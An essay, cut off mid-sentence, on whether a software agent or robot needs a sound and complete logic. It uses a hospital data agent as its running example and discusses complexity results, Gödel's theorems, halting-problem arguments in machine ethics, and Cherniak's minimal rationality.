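# Must a Software Agent or Robot Have a Complete and Sound Logic?

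## What the requirement means and who has rejected it

A software agent is a program that chooses its own actions in pursuit of goals, and a robot is a machine controlled by such a program. Both have to draw conclusions from the information they hold, and their logic is the set of rules they use to do so. A logic is sound if it proves only what follows from the premises, and complete if it proves everything that follows. Logicians value both properties in a system built for mathematics, but it is less clear that a machine that acts among people needs them. Vincent Wiegel (2007) addressed this in the epilogue of *SophoLab*, a doctoral thesis on building agents that can reason morally. Wiegel found it inconceivable that agents and robots should reason without any logic, but wrote that "they need not necessarily have a complete and sound logic system."

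Wiegel then moved on to the software without saying how much logic would be enough, or whether an agent could more safely lose soundness or completeness. Anyone who specifies an agent or judges whether one is fit for use needs both answers.

A hospital might run a data agent, a program that holds test results and decides who receives them. The agent must tell a patient's doctor about a new result and must not tell the patient's insurer. A blood test result has just come in for Ms Berg, whose doctor is Dr Adams. Even here the agent has to infer that it must send the result to Dr Adams, because nobody has stored that instruction.

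### Sound, complete, decidable, consistent

A premise is a sentence that the agent starts from. A rule of inference lets the agent derive a sentence of one form from sentences of specified forms. For example, the rule called modus ponens lets it derive B from "if A then B" and A. A proof system is a set of such rules, and a proof is a finite list of sentences, each of which is either a premise or follows from earlier sentences by a rule. For example, the premises "if Dr Adams treats Ms Berg, Dr Adams must get her result" and "Dr Adams treats Ms Berg", followed by the conclusion "Dr Adams must get her result", form a three-line proof.

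So far this is only the shuffling of sentences, and truth has not come into it. A conclusion follows from premises when every possible situation in which all the premises are true is one in which the conclusion is true as well. Logicians write Γ ⊨ φ for this, with Γ for the set of premises and φ for the conclusion. They write Γ ⊢ φ for the separate fact that the system contains a proof of φ from Γ. The two properties link the two symbols:

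- Soundness: if Γ ⊢ φ, then Γ ⊨ φ.
- Completeness: if Γ ⊨ φ, then Γ ⊢ φ.

An unsound system might let the agent infer "Dr Adams treats Ms Berg" from "if Dr Adams treats a patient, Dr Adams gets her result" and "Dr Adams got Ms Berg's result". This doesn't follow, because Dr Adams may have got the result for another reason, such as running the laboratory. A system consisting only of modus ponens is incomplete. Everything it derives follows from the premises, but it cannot derive "Ms Berg is not on the ward" from "if Ms Berg is on the ward, her file is open" and "her file is not open", although that follows too.

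Either property is easy to achieve without the other. A system with no rules is sound because it proves nothing beyond its premises. A system whose one rule allows any sentence to be inferred is complete because it can prove everything that follows from its premises. A meaningful requirement therefore has to combine the two, or specify how much of one can be given up and for what benefit.

A logic is decidable if some procedure always halts with the right yes or no on whether a conclusion follows. Propositional logic, which deals only in whole statements joined by "and", "or", "not" and "if", is decidable by truth table. The table lists every combination of true and false for the simple statements, and the conclusion follows if no row makes the premises true and the conclusion false. Three simple statements need 8 rows, and thirty need more than a billion. Completeness is weaker than decidability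 because it guarantees only that a proof exists for whatever follows. A search for a proof of something that does not follow may run for ever, and even a successful search has no fixed time limit.

A set of beliefs is consistent if no contradiction follows from it. "Everyone on the ward has an insurer", "Ms Berg is on the ward" and "Ms Berg has no insurer" are inconsistent, although any two of them could be true together. In classical logic every sentence follows from a contradiction, so a sound and complete reasoner with those three beliefs could prove that the insurer ought to have the file. Soundness also does not protect against errors in the records, so if the database names the wrong doctor, a sound reasoner will send the result to that doctor.

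### Three things that people call complete

Completeness as defined above is a property of proof systems. A theory, meaning a set of sentences put forward as the truth about some subject, is complete in a different sense if, for every sentence in its language, it proves either that sentence or its negation. Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931 shows that any consistent theory that contains basic arithmetic, and whose axioms a program could list, leaves some arithmetical sentence neither proved nor disproved. But Gödel had proved shortly before that the standard proof system for first-order logic (the logic of "all" and "some") is complete in the first sense, meaning that it can derive whatever follows from a set of premises.

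The two results are compatible. If the hospital's records contain nothing about Ms Berg's family, then neither "Ms Berg has a sister" nor its negation follows from them, and a complete proof system should prove neither. So the incompleteness theorem is not by itself a reason why a robot could not have a complete logic, though people often cite it as one. There are other reasons, which concern computation.

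People also call a set of moral rules complete when it gives a verdict in every case. The hospital agent's two duties are incomplete in this sense because they give no verdict on an employer who asks for the result or a neighbour who telephones the ward. A stronger proof system would not help, since there is no verdict for it to derive. The hospital could cover these cases by adding the rule "give the result to nobody else", which an agent with very little logic could apply. Wiegel uses the word in something like this sense in hoping that computer experiments will test philosophical theories for "completeness and consistency". In the epilogue, however, the pairing with "sound" and the phrase "logic system" suggest that "complete" describes the proof system.

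### The agent's logic and the designer's logic

The agent's internal logic is the set of inference rules it uses itself. An external logic is one that designers or a separate checker use to describe the agent or test what it does. The two can differ to any degree. Suppose the hospital agent is only a table with patients in one column and permitted recipients in the other. It has almost no internal logic, but a designer could still use as rich a logic as needed to prove that no row lets the agent send a result to an insurer.

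Much of the formal literature on agents describes them from the outside. Aucher (2010), in *An Internal Version of Epistemic Logic*, calls the traditional approach to epistemic logic, the logic of knowledge and belief, "the perfect external approach", in which the modeller is omniscient about the situation. A completeness theorem for such a logic concerns what the modeller can prove about the agents, and doesn't show that the agents can prove anything.

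How demanding the requirement is depends heavily on whether it applies to the logic a designer uses to reason about the agent or the logic the agent itself uses. A designer can spend a month on a proof before the agent goes into service, but the agent has to answer while a doctor waits.

### McCarthy, Halpern and Wiegel

John McCarthy, the Stanford computer scientist who named artificial intelligence, saw an agent's internal logic as central to the field. In *Concepts of Logical AI*, McCarthy (2000) described an agent that stores sentences about its world, its goals and its current situation, and decides what to do by inferring that a course of action is appropriate to its goals.

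McCarthy (1997), in *Modality, Si! Modal Logic, No!*, doubted that modal logic, the family of logics with special operators for "necessarily", "knows that" or "ought", would be enough for such an agent. An agent has to reason about what it and others know, want and owe, and McCarthy thought that modal logics could not express enough of this. In one example, Pat knows Mike's telephone number. Mike and Mary share a telephone, so their numbers are the same, but Pat may well not know Mary's number. To handle this, McCarthy distinguished the number from the concept of the number, so that *telephone(mike) = telephone(mary)* is true while *Telephone(Mike) = Telephone(Mary)*, with capitals for concepts, is false. McCarthy also wanted programs to be able to introduce a new modality, such as owing money, as easily as a new predicate.

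These complaints are about expressive power. McCarthy offered examples as challenges to modal logic but had no proof that it would fail. He mentioned completeness once, in a footnote on another researcher's logic that Halpern and a colleague had shown to be incomplete, and set that aside as "a different complaint".

The note started a debate in Erik Sandewall's *Electronic Newsletter on Reasoning about Actions and Change* (2000). Heinrich Wansing answered it, the computer scientist Joseph Halpern defended modal logic in July 1999, McCarthy responded, and Halpern wrote again in May 2000 in *On the Adequacy of Modal Logic II*. By then the debate had shifted to McCarthy's wish for robots to be able to reason in ZFC, the standard set theory, which can express nearly all of mathematics. Halpern objected that ZFC is "highly undecidable". More fundamentally, Halpern did not see why robots should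 do more formal reasoning than people, who do little of it when they decide how to act. Halpern granted that logic helps people who design robots get subtle points straight, but doubted that it would be "as useful for the robots themselves".

McCarthy (2000), in *Modality for Robots II*, quoted this passage and replied to it the following month. A machine as intelligent as a person, McCarthy argued, has to be capable of using the tools that its human designers find useful, and logic is one of them. McCarthy feared that Halpern had given up on human-level AI altogether. As to how people reason about the effects of their actions, McCarthy conceded that they do not do it in mathematical logic, but held that the AI systems based on mathematical logic had been the most successful ones. (That was a judgement of the year 2000, long before agents built on language models.)

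The argument from designers to robots does not establish that a robot must make all its decisions by proof. A human designer uses logic as a tool for hard problems and otherwise manages without it, and a robot with that ability could do the same. The argument also covers only machines meant to match people in every ability, and the hospital agent is not one of them.

McCarthy argued that any system that can express common sense will be undecidable. He recommended building reasoners for set theory that can be restricted to subsets of the inferences, and adding good heuristics. He considered the theorem provers of the day "insufficiently controllable" for this. But a reasoner restricted in that way is incomplete if the restriction leaves out something that follows. So the best-known advocate of robots that reason in logic did not require them to derive everything either. He and Halpern disagreed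 over whether the internal logic should be formal.

Wiegel took Halpern's side and carried it over to moral agents. Logic can play three roles in software engineering, as a language for specifying a program, for implementing it and for validating it, and Wiegel used modal logic mainly for specification. A typical formula is

Bᵢ(G(φ)) → O([i STIT φ])

which reads: if agent i believes that φ is morally good, then i ought to see to it that φ. No program proved anything with such formulas. Wiegel translated them by hand into JACK, a programming language for belief-desire-intention agents, which are programs organised around stored beliefs, goals, and plans to which they commit themselves.

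Some of Wiegel's reasons were practical. No compiler for modal logic existed, and using the notation informally let him avoid choosing among rival modal systems. A more general reason was that Halpern and Yoram Moses had shown that deciding whether a formula is valid is PSPACE-complete for several standard modal logics. Computer scientists suspect that no algorithm can solve PSPACE-complete problems in time polynomial in the length of the input, so automation might not be feasible. Wiegel added that people solve all kinds of problems and dilemmas without formal logic.

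This is a fair argument against requiring completeness, but it has little bearing on soundness. The PSPACE result applies to a prover that must always determine correctly whether a conclusion follows. A prover that gives up after a tenth of a second can still be sound, and it avoids the difficulty by failing to prove some conclusions that do follow. The comparison with people is relevant to soundness, since people often jump to conclusions, but it shows only that they get by despite this. A hospital may want a program that handles everyone's blood tests to reason more reliably than that.

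Early in the thesis, Wiegel lists being "logically consistent" among the abilities that moral discourse takes for granted, which could reintroduce the completeness requirement. In classical logic, φ follows from Γ exactly when Γ together with "not φ" is inconsistent. An agent that could detect every inconsistency in any set of beliefs could therefore determine whether a given conclusion follows from any set of beliefs. The thesis can require consistency without requiring completeness only if the agent's beliefs happen to be consistent or someone else checks them.

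### Minsky's earlier objection

A quarter of a century before this exchange, Marvin Minsky (1974), in *A Framework for Representing Knowledge*, had attacked both completeness and consistency as goals for AI. "Completeness is no rare prize", Minsky wrote, because any exhaustive search has it, and a programmer can complete any system by running a complete one alongside it and alternating their steps. That is right about proof systems, though the combination is sound only if both parts are. Consistency Minsky thought neither necessary nor even desirable in a developing intelligence, where what counts is how the system handles conflict and learns from mistakes. (Minsky glossed consistency as "No false statements can be proven", which is closer to soundness, so the attack lands on both.)

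The best argument in the chapter is about crossing a road. A robot cannot wait for a proof that no car is coming, because there usually won't be one. A program in PLANNER, a programming language of the time, could make a limited attempt to prove that a car *is* coming and let the robot cross if the attempt failed. That inference is unsound, because the search may have missed a car, but without it the robot would stay on the kerb.

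### The decisions to make

Whoever sets the requirement for the hospital agent, or for a more ambitious machine, has to decide:

1. whether to demand a sound and complete internal logic at all, which depends on whether any machine could have one and still answer in time;
2. how much inference is the least that will do, given that an agent which holds "Dr Adams treats Ms Berg" and the duty to inform her doctor, and cannot put the two together, is hardly reasoning;
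3. which sound rules to keep if completeness goes, so that the designers know beforehand what the agent will miss;
4. how much unsound inference to allow, for instance whether the agent may assume that last week's doctor is still this week's;
5. how to write the duties so that a reasoner of limited power can act on them;
6. what the agent does with Ms Berg's result if time runs out before it reaches a conclusion;
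7. what to check from outside and in which logic, including whether to go as far as those researchers who would have a robot prove each action permissible before taking it.

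## Whether any agent could meet the requirement

How much logic anyone can demand of an agent depends on the language in which it holds its beliefs. The more expressive the language, the harder it is to work out what follows from those beliefs, and the most expressive languages have no complete proof system. A designer can still make the agent's logic sound in any language by using only rules that preserve truth.

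| Language | What it can express | Sound and complete proof system? | Procedure that always answers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propositional logic | whole statements joined by "and", "or", "not", "if" | yes | yes, but slow at worst |
| Logics of knowledge and belief | also who knows or believes what | yes | yes, and often slower still |
| First-order logic | "all" and "some" individuals | yes | no |
| Second-order logic | also "all" and "some" properties | no | no |

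### Propositional logic

If the hospital agent holds only propositional beliefs, it can show that a conclusion does not follow from them by producing one row of the truth table that makes the premises true and the conclusion false. A machine can check such a row quickly. Showing that a conclusion does follow may require going through every row. A problem is in the class coNP if every "no" answer has a short proof that a machine can check in polynomial time, and in NP if every "yes" answer does. Deciding whether a set of beliefs is consistent is an NP problem, because one row that makes all the beliefs true proves that they are consistent.

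Propositional consequence is coNP-complete, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in coNP and NP. Few computer scientists expect such an algorithm to exist. The conjecture that P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time, is smaller than NP is often regarded as the most fundamental in theoretical computer science, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory*. If the conjecture is true, every sound and complete procedure for propositional logic takes more than polynomial time on some inputs.

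The philosopher Christopher Cherniak worked out what this could mean for an agent that keeps its beliefs consistent. Cherniak (1988), in *Undebuggability and Cognitive Science*, imagined a computer that checks one row of a truth table in the time light takes to cross a proton, and asked how many beliefs it could have tested since the big bang. The sum goes as follows:

- A proton is about 10⁻¹³ cm across and light travels 3 × 10¹⁰ cm a second, so the computer checks about 3 × 10²³ rows a second.
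- Cherniak took the universe to be 20 billion years old, or 6.3 × 10¹⁷ seconds, which allows just under 2 × 10⁴¹ rows.
- A table for 138 logically independent propositions has 2¹³⁸ rows, or about 3.5 × 10⁴¹.

So 138 propositions are too many, though 137 would just fit. The time the article prints for a single row is about nine times too long, but the total uses the right rate, so the conclusion holds. With today's figure of 13.8 billion years for the age of the universe, there is time for only 1.3 × 10⁴¹ rows, too few for 137 propositions. A more accurate proton diameter, about 1.7 times as large, lowers the limit to 135. These corrections make little difference because doubling the machine's speed allows only one more proposition. In the same article, Cherniak guessed that a human mind holds some 2.3 million concepts, facts, memories and goals.

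The size of the truth table in the example depends on the number of simple statements in the beliefs, not on the number of beliefs. The computer has to finish the table only if the beliefs are inconsistent, since otherwise it can stop at the first row that makes them all true. More importantly, the truth table is about the slowest method there is. If an agent believes A₁, "if A₁ then A₂", "if A₂ then A₃" and so on up to A₁₃₈, it can follow the chain to the end in 137 steps.

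Modern satisfiability solvers, which test propositional formulas for consistency, exploit this sort of structure. A solver provisionally sets one statement to true and works out what follows. When it reaches a contradiction, it records the combination of settings that caused it, so that it never tries that combination again. Solvers now routinely handle formulas from hardware and software checking that contain more than a million simple statements. A truth table for a formula with a million statements would have 2 to the millionth power rows.

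But a solver can also fail on a small problem. Suppose the hospital agent believes that twenty patients each have a bed, that there are nineteen beds and that no two patients share one. These beliefs involve only 380 simple statements of the form "patient 7 has bed 12", and a person can easily see that they contradict each other. But Armin Haken proved in 1985 that refutations of such formulas by resolution, the rule behind most solvers, grow exponentially with the number of patients. A solver without some special provision for counting will not finish in a reasonable time.

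In *A Fundamental Tradeoff in Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* (1985), Hector Levesque and Ronald Brachman considered the reply that hard cases are rare. They granted that a mathematician might happily leave a theorem prover running for months, but a robot that needs to know whether it is raining before it can act may get stuck on a trivial subgoal that happens to be logically difficult. They added that nobody seemed able to say what an average case was like. That objection is weaker now, because a designer can test a solver on thousands of formulas of the kind the agent will meet. Even so, a good record on these tests does not guarantee that the solver will handle the next formula quickly. It is reasonable to demand that a propositional agent be sound, complete, and fast on a tested range of problems, but not that it be fast on every problem its language can express.

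### Knowledge and belief

The hospital agent may also have to reason about what others know, such as whether Dr Adams knows that Ms Berg has not yet seen her result. Wiegel's case against automating such reasoning rested on the PSPACE result of Halpern and Moses. PSPACE is the class of problems that a machine can solve with memory polynomial in the length of the input, however long it takes. PSPACE contains both NP and coNP.

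The difficulty of the reasoning depends on what is assumed about knowledge and on the number of agents. In 1992, Halpern and Moses set out results for five standard systems. The weakest, K, assumes little more than that an agent knows whatever follows from what it knows. T adds that whatever an agent knows is true, and S4 adds that an agent knows what it knows. Deciding validity in these three systems is PSPACE-complete even for a single agent. S5 adds that an agent knows when it does not know something. KD45 is the counterpart for belief, where beliefs may be false but never contradict one another. For a single agent, deciding validity in S5 and KD45 is coNP-complete, as it is in propositional logic, and the textbook *Reasoning About Knowledge* gives the matching NP-completeness results for satisfiability. With two or more agents, deciding validity in S5 and KD45 is also PSPACE-complete.

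The jump comes from nesting. An agent with perfect insight into its own knowledge gains nothing from "I know that I know", so such formulas reduce to short ones. A prover can't shorten "Dr Adams knows that Ms Berg does not know that Dr Adams knows" in this way, and has to follow each layer into further imagined situations. Common knowledge, where everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end, makes the problem harder still. With two or more agents, it is then complete for EXPTIME, the class of problems solvable in exponential time, and provably has no polynomial-time algorithm.

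If the designers limit how deeply statements about knowledge may nest, reasoning about several people in S5 or KD45 has the same computational complexity as reasoning in propositional logic. A hospital agent that only asks whether a doctor has seen a result needs little nesting, so it avoids these problems.

### First-order logic and beyond

If the agent's logic includes "all" and "some", a single rule can cover every patient. Gödel's completeness theorem shows that this logic has a sound and complete proof system, but in 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing each showed that no procedure can always determine whether a statement follows from given premises. Turing's argument uses the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will ever stop on a given input.

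No program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will stop. This is called the halting problem. If a program H could solve it, a programmer could write a program D that takes the text of any program, uses H to find out whether that program stops when given its own text, and then does the opposite, looping forever if the program stops and stopping if it doesn't. Given its own text, D would stop exactly if it did not stop, so H cannot exist. For any program and input, one can write first-order premises that describe the computation step by step, and a conclusion that means the program stops. The conclusion follows from the premises exactly when the program does stop, so a decision procedure for first-order logic would solve the halting problem.

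Yet a first-order agent could meet the requirement as worded by going through all possible proofs in order of length. On some questions whose answer is no, it would never finish. Much philosophy assumes an ideally rational agent who can always tell whether a sentence follows from given premises. Cherniak pointed out that Church had proved that no algorithm can do this, and he could find no earlier discussion of the point.

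The undecidability depends on there being no fixed limit on the number of things under discussion. If the hospital's database lists all 4,000 patients, "every patient has a doctor" is short for 4,000 statements joined by "and", one for each patient, so the agent needs only propositional logic, though with a larger formula.

Arithmetic raises a different difficulty. A first-order agent can eventually find whatever follows from its axioms about the whole numbers, but by Gödel's incompleteness theorem some arithmetical truths will not follow, whatever true axioms its designers write down. So no program can list exactly the arithmetical truths, however long it runs, whereas a program can list everything that is valid in first-order logic. (Addition alone is easier. Mojżesz Presburger gave a decision procedure for it in 1929, so an agent that only adds up doses can escape the problem.)

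Second-order logic also allows statements about all properties of individuals. A few of its axioms can describe the whole numbers exactly, so that an arithmetical sentence is true if and only if it follows from them. A sound and complete proof system for second-order logic would therefore let a program list all arithmetical truths, which is impossible. Even an agent with unlimited time could not meet the requirement, since any sound rules its designers chose would leave some consequences without a proof. McCarthy's robots that reason in ZFC would not have this problem, because ZFC is a first-order theory. Deciding what follows from its axioms is no harder in principle than deciding first-order logic itself.

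### Why an agent cannot certify its own logic

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that a consistent agent cannot prove its own logic consistent if that logic includes enough arithmetic to describe proofs by coding sentences as numbers. Someone who has to approve such an agent therefore cannot get this proof from the agent itself.

Call the agent's system T. Gödel showed how to construct a sentence G that is equivalent, within T, to the statement that T does not prove G. Suppose T did prove G. Then T could confirm by calculation that this proof exists, and so it would also prove that G is provable, which contradicts G. So if T is consistent, it does not prove G. This argument is elementary enough to carry out inside T itself, which gives

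T ⊢ Con(T) → G

where Con(T) is the arithmetical sentence that expresses the consistency of T. If T could prove Con(T), modus ponens would deliver G, and T cannot prove G. Hence T cannot prove its own consistency. It cannot prove its own soundness either, because a sound system is consistent and T could draw that conclusion.

An inconsistent system, by contrast, proves every sentence, including the one that expresses its own consistency. If a robot of this kind printed a proof of its own consistency, it would have shown that it was inconsistent.

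The theorem does not prevent someone else from supplying the proof. In 1936 Gerhard Gentzen proved the consistency of ordinary arithmetic using a principle that cannot be proved within arithmetic. Designers can do something similar for a robot if they are willing to trust assumptions that the robot's own system lacks. A hospital agent that only looks up rows in a table has too little arithmetic for the theorem to apply, and a separate program can check all of its logic.

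### Restricting the language

Levesque and Brachman drew a practical lesson from the results on decidability and complexity for a component that only reports to the rest of an agent whether a sentence follows from the agent's stored beliefs. Making the prover faster still doesn't guarantee an answer. Having it stop after a fixed time and answer "unknown" does, and Levesque and Brachman accepted that this is a much less serious error than answering "yes" when the correct answer is "no". But they worried that nobody could then specify what the component would answer without describing the particular program.

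They preferred to restrict what the agent can believe. They observed that first-order logic serves mostly to leave details unspecified in an agent's store of beliefs, whereas mathematicians use it to describe infinite collections. "Ms Berg's doctor is Dr Adams or Dr Chen" leaves out which of them it is, and "someone on the ward has seen the result" leaves out who. A reasoner has to consider the possible cases, and these multiply as such facts are combined. Lecture slides by Brachman and Levesque (2005) give the example of thirty either-or facts, which produce about a billion combinations.

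An ordinary database has no such gaps. It names each doctor and patient, and whatever it does not list counts as false, so the agent can answer questions by looking up and counting. Rules of the form "if P₁ and P₂ and ..., then Q", which the programming language Prolog uses, are slightly more powerful. The hospital agent's duty fits this form: if x treats y, and r is y's result, then x must get r. If a fixed set of rules mentions only individuals that the database already names, an agent can derive every fact that follows from them in polynomial time, using little more than modus ponens. The hospital agent can therefore meet the full requirement and answer in milliseconds, provided it never has to hold a belief like the one about Dr Adams or Dr Chen.

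A designer who goes beyond such a language has to be careful. *The Tractability of Subsumption in Frame-Based Description Languages* (Brachman and Levesque, 1984) compares two small languages for defining concepts and finds the difficulty of inference "perilously sensitive" to small changes. The languages differ by a single construct, which narrows a relation such as "child" to "child who is a doctor". A program can decide in polynomial time whether one concept includes another in the smaller language, but adding the construct makes the problem at least as hard as anything in coNP.

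In *Two Theses of Knowledge Representation* (1991), Jon Doyle and Ramesh Patil thought that this policy defeated its own purpose. They drew on long experience with NIKL, a system with a restricted language for defining concepts, and listed everyday concepts, several of them medical, that such languages could not define. Essential hypertension is high blood pressure with none of the known causes, so defining it requires negation. A person is at risk of infection after contact with someone who is infected or at risk, so that concept requires "or" and a definition that refers to itself. Users who meet these limits either build their own extensions outside the system, where the old problems return, or enter the concept as a label with no definition. The system is then complete only for a language that cannot express what the user meant.

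Doyle and Patil also objected to the standard itself. A system that must understand every consequence of a definition before accepting it cannot store knowledge that is still only partly understood. A promise to be fast enough for the most critical application means little, because some task will always need an answer sooner. They recommended using a fully expressive language, tolerating incomplete inference, and basing the effort spent on each inference on the value of its conclusion.

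Doyle and Patil's case against restricted languages is strong for general-purpose systems, which were their target, but weaker for an agent with one job. Even in medicine, restricted languages have done better than they expected. SNOMED CT, a clinical vocabulary that hospitals in many countries use, has more than 350,000 concepts. Its definitions use a language without "or" or "not", and programs can classify them in polynomial time. Doyle and Patil do establish that somebody has to check that the language can express the agent's intended beliefs before demanding completeness. If the ward's handover notes often name two possible doctors, a complete reasoner that cannot record this is the wrong choice.

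### The halting problem and moral machines

Some writers have used the halting problem to argue that no machine could be relied on to act morally. Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014), in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, present a series of trolley cases, in which someone must decide where a runaway trolley goes. In the early cases the agent has no good option or lacks information. In the last case it has a good option and the information needed to identify it. An engineer with a criminal past, who says she has repented, delivers the software for an automatic railway switch. A robot guard has the full source code. The guard must release her and let her install the software if it would never send a train onto a track where people are working, and must keep her in custody if it would do so on some input. She also promises that the program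 runs in time proportional to the length of its input, so it cannot loop for ever.

Even so, no robot can always choose correctly. For any program B and input y, somebody could write switch software that, on an input of length n, runs B on y for n steps and directs a train at the workers only if B has stopped by then. This software is always fast, and it is dangerous on some input exactly if B eventually stops on y. A robot that judged all software correctly would therefore solve the halting problem.

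The proof is correct, but it concerns a guard that must be right about every possible program. Englert and colleagues concede that the cases in which the guard fails may be rare and contrived, and that it is hard to say what "most programs" would mean. Within the story, declining to decide does not help the guard, because holding an innocent engineer indefinitely counts as wrong. Outside the story, the guard could let her go without installing the software, or it could require her to deliver a proof of safety with the code, as Englert and colleagues recommend for real autonomous machines. Checking a finished proof is a mechanical task that always ends. A guard that accepts only software with a valid proof will reject some harmless programs, but it will never install a dangerous one if the proof system is sound and the specification is right.

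Refusing to act is more dangerous in a military version of the case. A drone inspects the autopilots of road convoys and must use deadly force if, and only if, terrorists have tampered with the software. If it holds fire whenever it lacks a proof of tampering, it will kill no innocent passengers, but it may let a hijacked convoy crash. The theorem does not show which mistake is worse, so the designers must decide.

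Real robots have finite memory, so in principle one can find out whether a program loops by running it until it stops or returns to an earlier state. In practice this is infeasible, since even a thousand bits of memory have about 10³⁰¹ possible states. *Impossibility Results for the Online Verification of Ethical and Legal Behaviour* (van Leeuwen and Wiedermann, 2021) proves a related result that also covers robots with limited memory. It considers a module that judges whether what one robot does to another is ethical, in situations where the robot can act either ethically or unethically. If the module were small enough to run inside a robot, a programmer could build a robot that runs it on its own next action and then does the opposite of what the module predicts. So no such module is right about all robots. The paper's solution is to limit the programs that robots may run, which is the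 same kind of trade-off that Levesque and Brachman proposed for beliefs.

In *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, Massimo Passamonti (2024) describes a military drone on its way to destroy enemy aircraft. It has learned from data that it should destroy military targets, limit collateral damage and respect international law. Shortly before the strike, civilians gather at the site, apparently as human shields. The drone must now work out whether to abort, and it will strike unless it reaches a new decision. Passamonti imagines a "Moral Checking Machine" that would determine in advance whether the drone's deliberation will end. The halting problem rules out such a machine, so the drone might strike merely because it was still calculating. Passamonti draws the broader conclusion that machines which learn their moral principles from data cannot be moral agents.

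This does not follow. The halting problem rules out a checker that can tell whether any given program stops, but designers can often prove that one particular program does, and they can write it so that it must, for example by adding a timer that cuts off deliberation after two seconds. Passamonti extends the conclusion to any learning method, including neural networks, but a standard network produces each output after a fixed number of operations, and a program that runs it repeatedly can limit the number of repetitions. A drone with such limits will always stop deliberating, though it may well decide badly.

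Passamonti could answer that an action triggered by a timer is not a moral decision, since he holds that an agent does not act morally if it continues with earlier plans because it could not finish its reasoning. But his comparison with people is then uneven. He claims without evidence that a human operator would always reach a new decision, "even if that decision is to continue with the current action". People also freeze or run out of time. Englert and colleagues are more careful and make no claim about humans.

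If a computer could in principle reproduce everything that a human guard or operator does, the halting problem limits them just as it limits the robot. Exempting them would require an argument that human thought is not algorithmic. Gödel came close to one in a 1951 lecture, where he argued that either the human mind is not algorithmic, or there is an arithmetical truth it can never master, or both. Charlesworth (2016) points out that Gödel's argument assumes that human reasoning, if it is equivalent to a formal system, is consistent. That is a strong assumption. Even a non-algorithmic mind might be no better at reading an engineer's code.

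The drone's real defect is that it strikes by default. Its designers could have made it abort unless it confirmed the strike after its last look at the target. It would then have spared the civilians, even with the same calculation unfinished.

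## Setting the least logic an agent must have

A designer who needs more than a restricted language has to accept an agent that misses some of what follows from its beliefs, but there must be a limit to how much it can miss. If the hospital agent stores "Dr Adams treats Ms Berg" and the duty to send Ms Berg's doctor the result, and then sends nothing, it is fair to doubt that it believes either of them, because it may just be storing two strings of text.

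Cherniak (1981), in *Minimal Rationality*, asked how rational a creature must be to have beliefs and desires at all. He started from the idea that people attribute beliefs largely to predict behavior. In one story, Sherlock Holmes wants to find a hidden photograph. He has Watson throw a smoke bomb into the room and shout "fire", and the owner runs straight to the hiding place. Holmes can predict this because he assumes that she wants to keep the photograph and believes fire would destroy it, and he expects her to combine the two.

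### None, all or some

Under what Cherniak calls the assent theory, an agent believes exactly those statements that it would affirm, and it need not make any inferences. If the hospital agent answers "yes" when asked whether Dr Adams treats Ms Berg and whether her doctor must get the result, it has both beliefs, even if it never sends Dr Adams the result. Knowing an agent's beliefs in this sense therefore doesn't help us predict what it will do.

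At the other extreme, an agent would make every sound inference from its beliefs that is "apparently appropriate", meaning that by the agent's own beliefs the inference would help it to get what it wants. This ideal condition is already weaker than logical omniscience, the idealisation that an agent believes every logical consequence of what it believes, because it leaves out the useless consequences. Cherniak still rejected it, for three reasons:

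- Nobody applies it. Many people have accepted the axioms of arithmetic and wanted all their lives to know whether Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, follows from them. Their failure to find out is no evidence that they don't accept the axioms.
- No finite agent could meet it, as his calculation with 138 propositions illustrates for consistency. If beliefs required it, nobody would have any, and Holmes could predict nothing.
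- It would be irrational even to try, since the time spent on proofs would often be better spent on something else, such as staying alive.

The remaining option is the minimal condition, under which an agent with beliefs and desires makes some, but not necessarily all, of the sound inferences that seem appropriate. Cherniak's example is someone who supposedly believes "if it rains, the dam will break" and "it is raining", knows that he is below the dam, and wants to live. If he never concludes that the dam will break, the danger cannot be his reason for fleeing, and if he never draws such conclusions about anything, he has no beliefs.

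An agent has to choose useful inferences as well as carry them out. If it only derives "p and p", then "p and p and p", its inferences are sound but useless. An agent cannot always choose its next inference by making another inference, because it would have to choose that one too, and so on forever. At some point, its design has to determine the choice directly.

Cherniak added two conditions that are important for machines. An agent must not do too many things that are inappropriate given its beliefs, since otherwise a creature behaving at random would eventually qualify. For example, a hospital agent that sent every result to everyone would always inform the doctor, but it would also send results inappropriately. An agent must also remove some of the inconsistencies in its beliefs, including hidden ones such as "p", "if p then q" and "not q".

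### Feasible inferences and divided memory

Which inferences belong to the "some" depends on the agent. Anyone who predicts what people will do has a rough ranking of inferences by difficulty, which Cherniak calls a theory of feasible inferences, and expects people to make the easier ones more often. Most people get easily from "if p then q" to "if not q then not p". They find it much harder to get from

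∃x∀y(Fx → Gy) to ∀xFx → ∀xGx

where ∃x means "there is an x such that" and ∀x means "for every x". Yet here is an inference of much the same form: there is a nurse whose absence would close every ward, so if all the nurses are absent, every ward will close. That isn't hard at all. Difficulty seems to depend on how the reasoner represents the premises as well as on the logic.

Whether an agent makes an inference also depends on whether it has the premises in mind at the same time. *Rationality and the Structure of Human Memory* (Cherniak, 1983) drew on the psychology of its time, which divided memory into a large long-term store and a short-term one that holds about six items. Only what is in the short-term store can serve as a premise. Jones may prove that a = b, prove much later that b = c, and then wonder whether a = c, because he still believes both equations but isn't thinking of them.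 Smith holds a lit match over a petrol tank to see whether it is empty, although he knows that flames ignite petrol and that his match is burning. On Cherniak's account, Smith has filed the first fact under ways of lighting fires and the match under ways of seeing in the dark, and he looked only in the second file.

Filing beliefs this way has benefits as well as drawbacks, and Cherniak concluded that "global rationality requires some local irrationality." A person can't search a whole memory before each decision, so it helps to keep related beliefs together and search only those. The search takes too long if there are too few compartments, but with too many, the person never considers some related beliefs together.

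He also argued that the standard is higher for beliefs the agent is considering. If someone shows Jones both equations and he still can't see that a = c, the natural explanation is that he hasn't understood them.

Smith's excuse is weaker for a computer that can search 4,000 patient records in an instant. But hospitals may keep staff rotas and laboratory results in separate systems. If the rota shows that Dr Chen has taken over from Dr Adams, and the agent consults only the laboratory system, it can send the result to Dr Adams even though its own files name Dr Chen.

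### Why stored premises are not enough

Bringing the premises together still does not produce a conclusion. In 1895, Lewis Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, imagined a tortoise who accepts two premises from Euclid:

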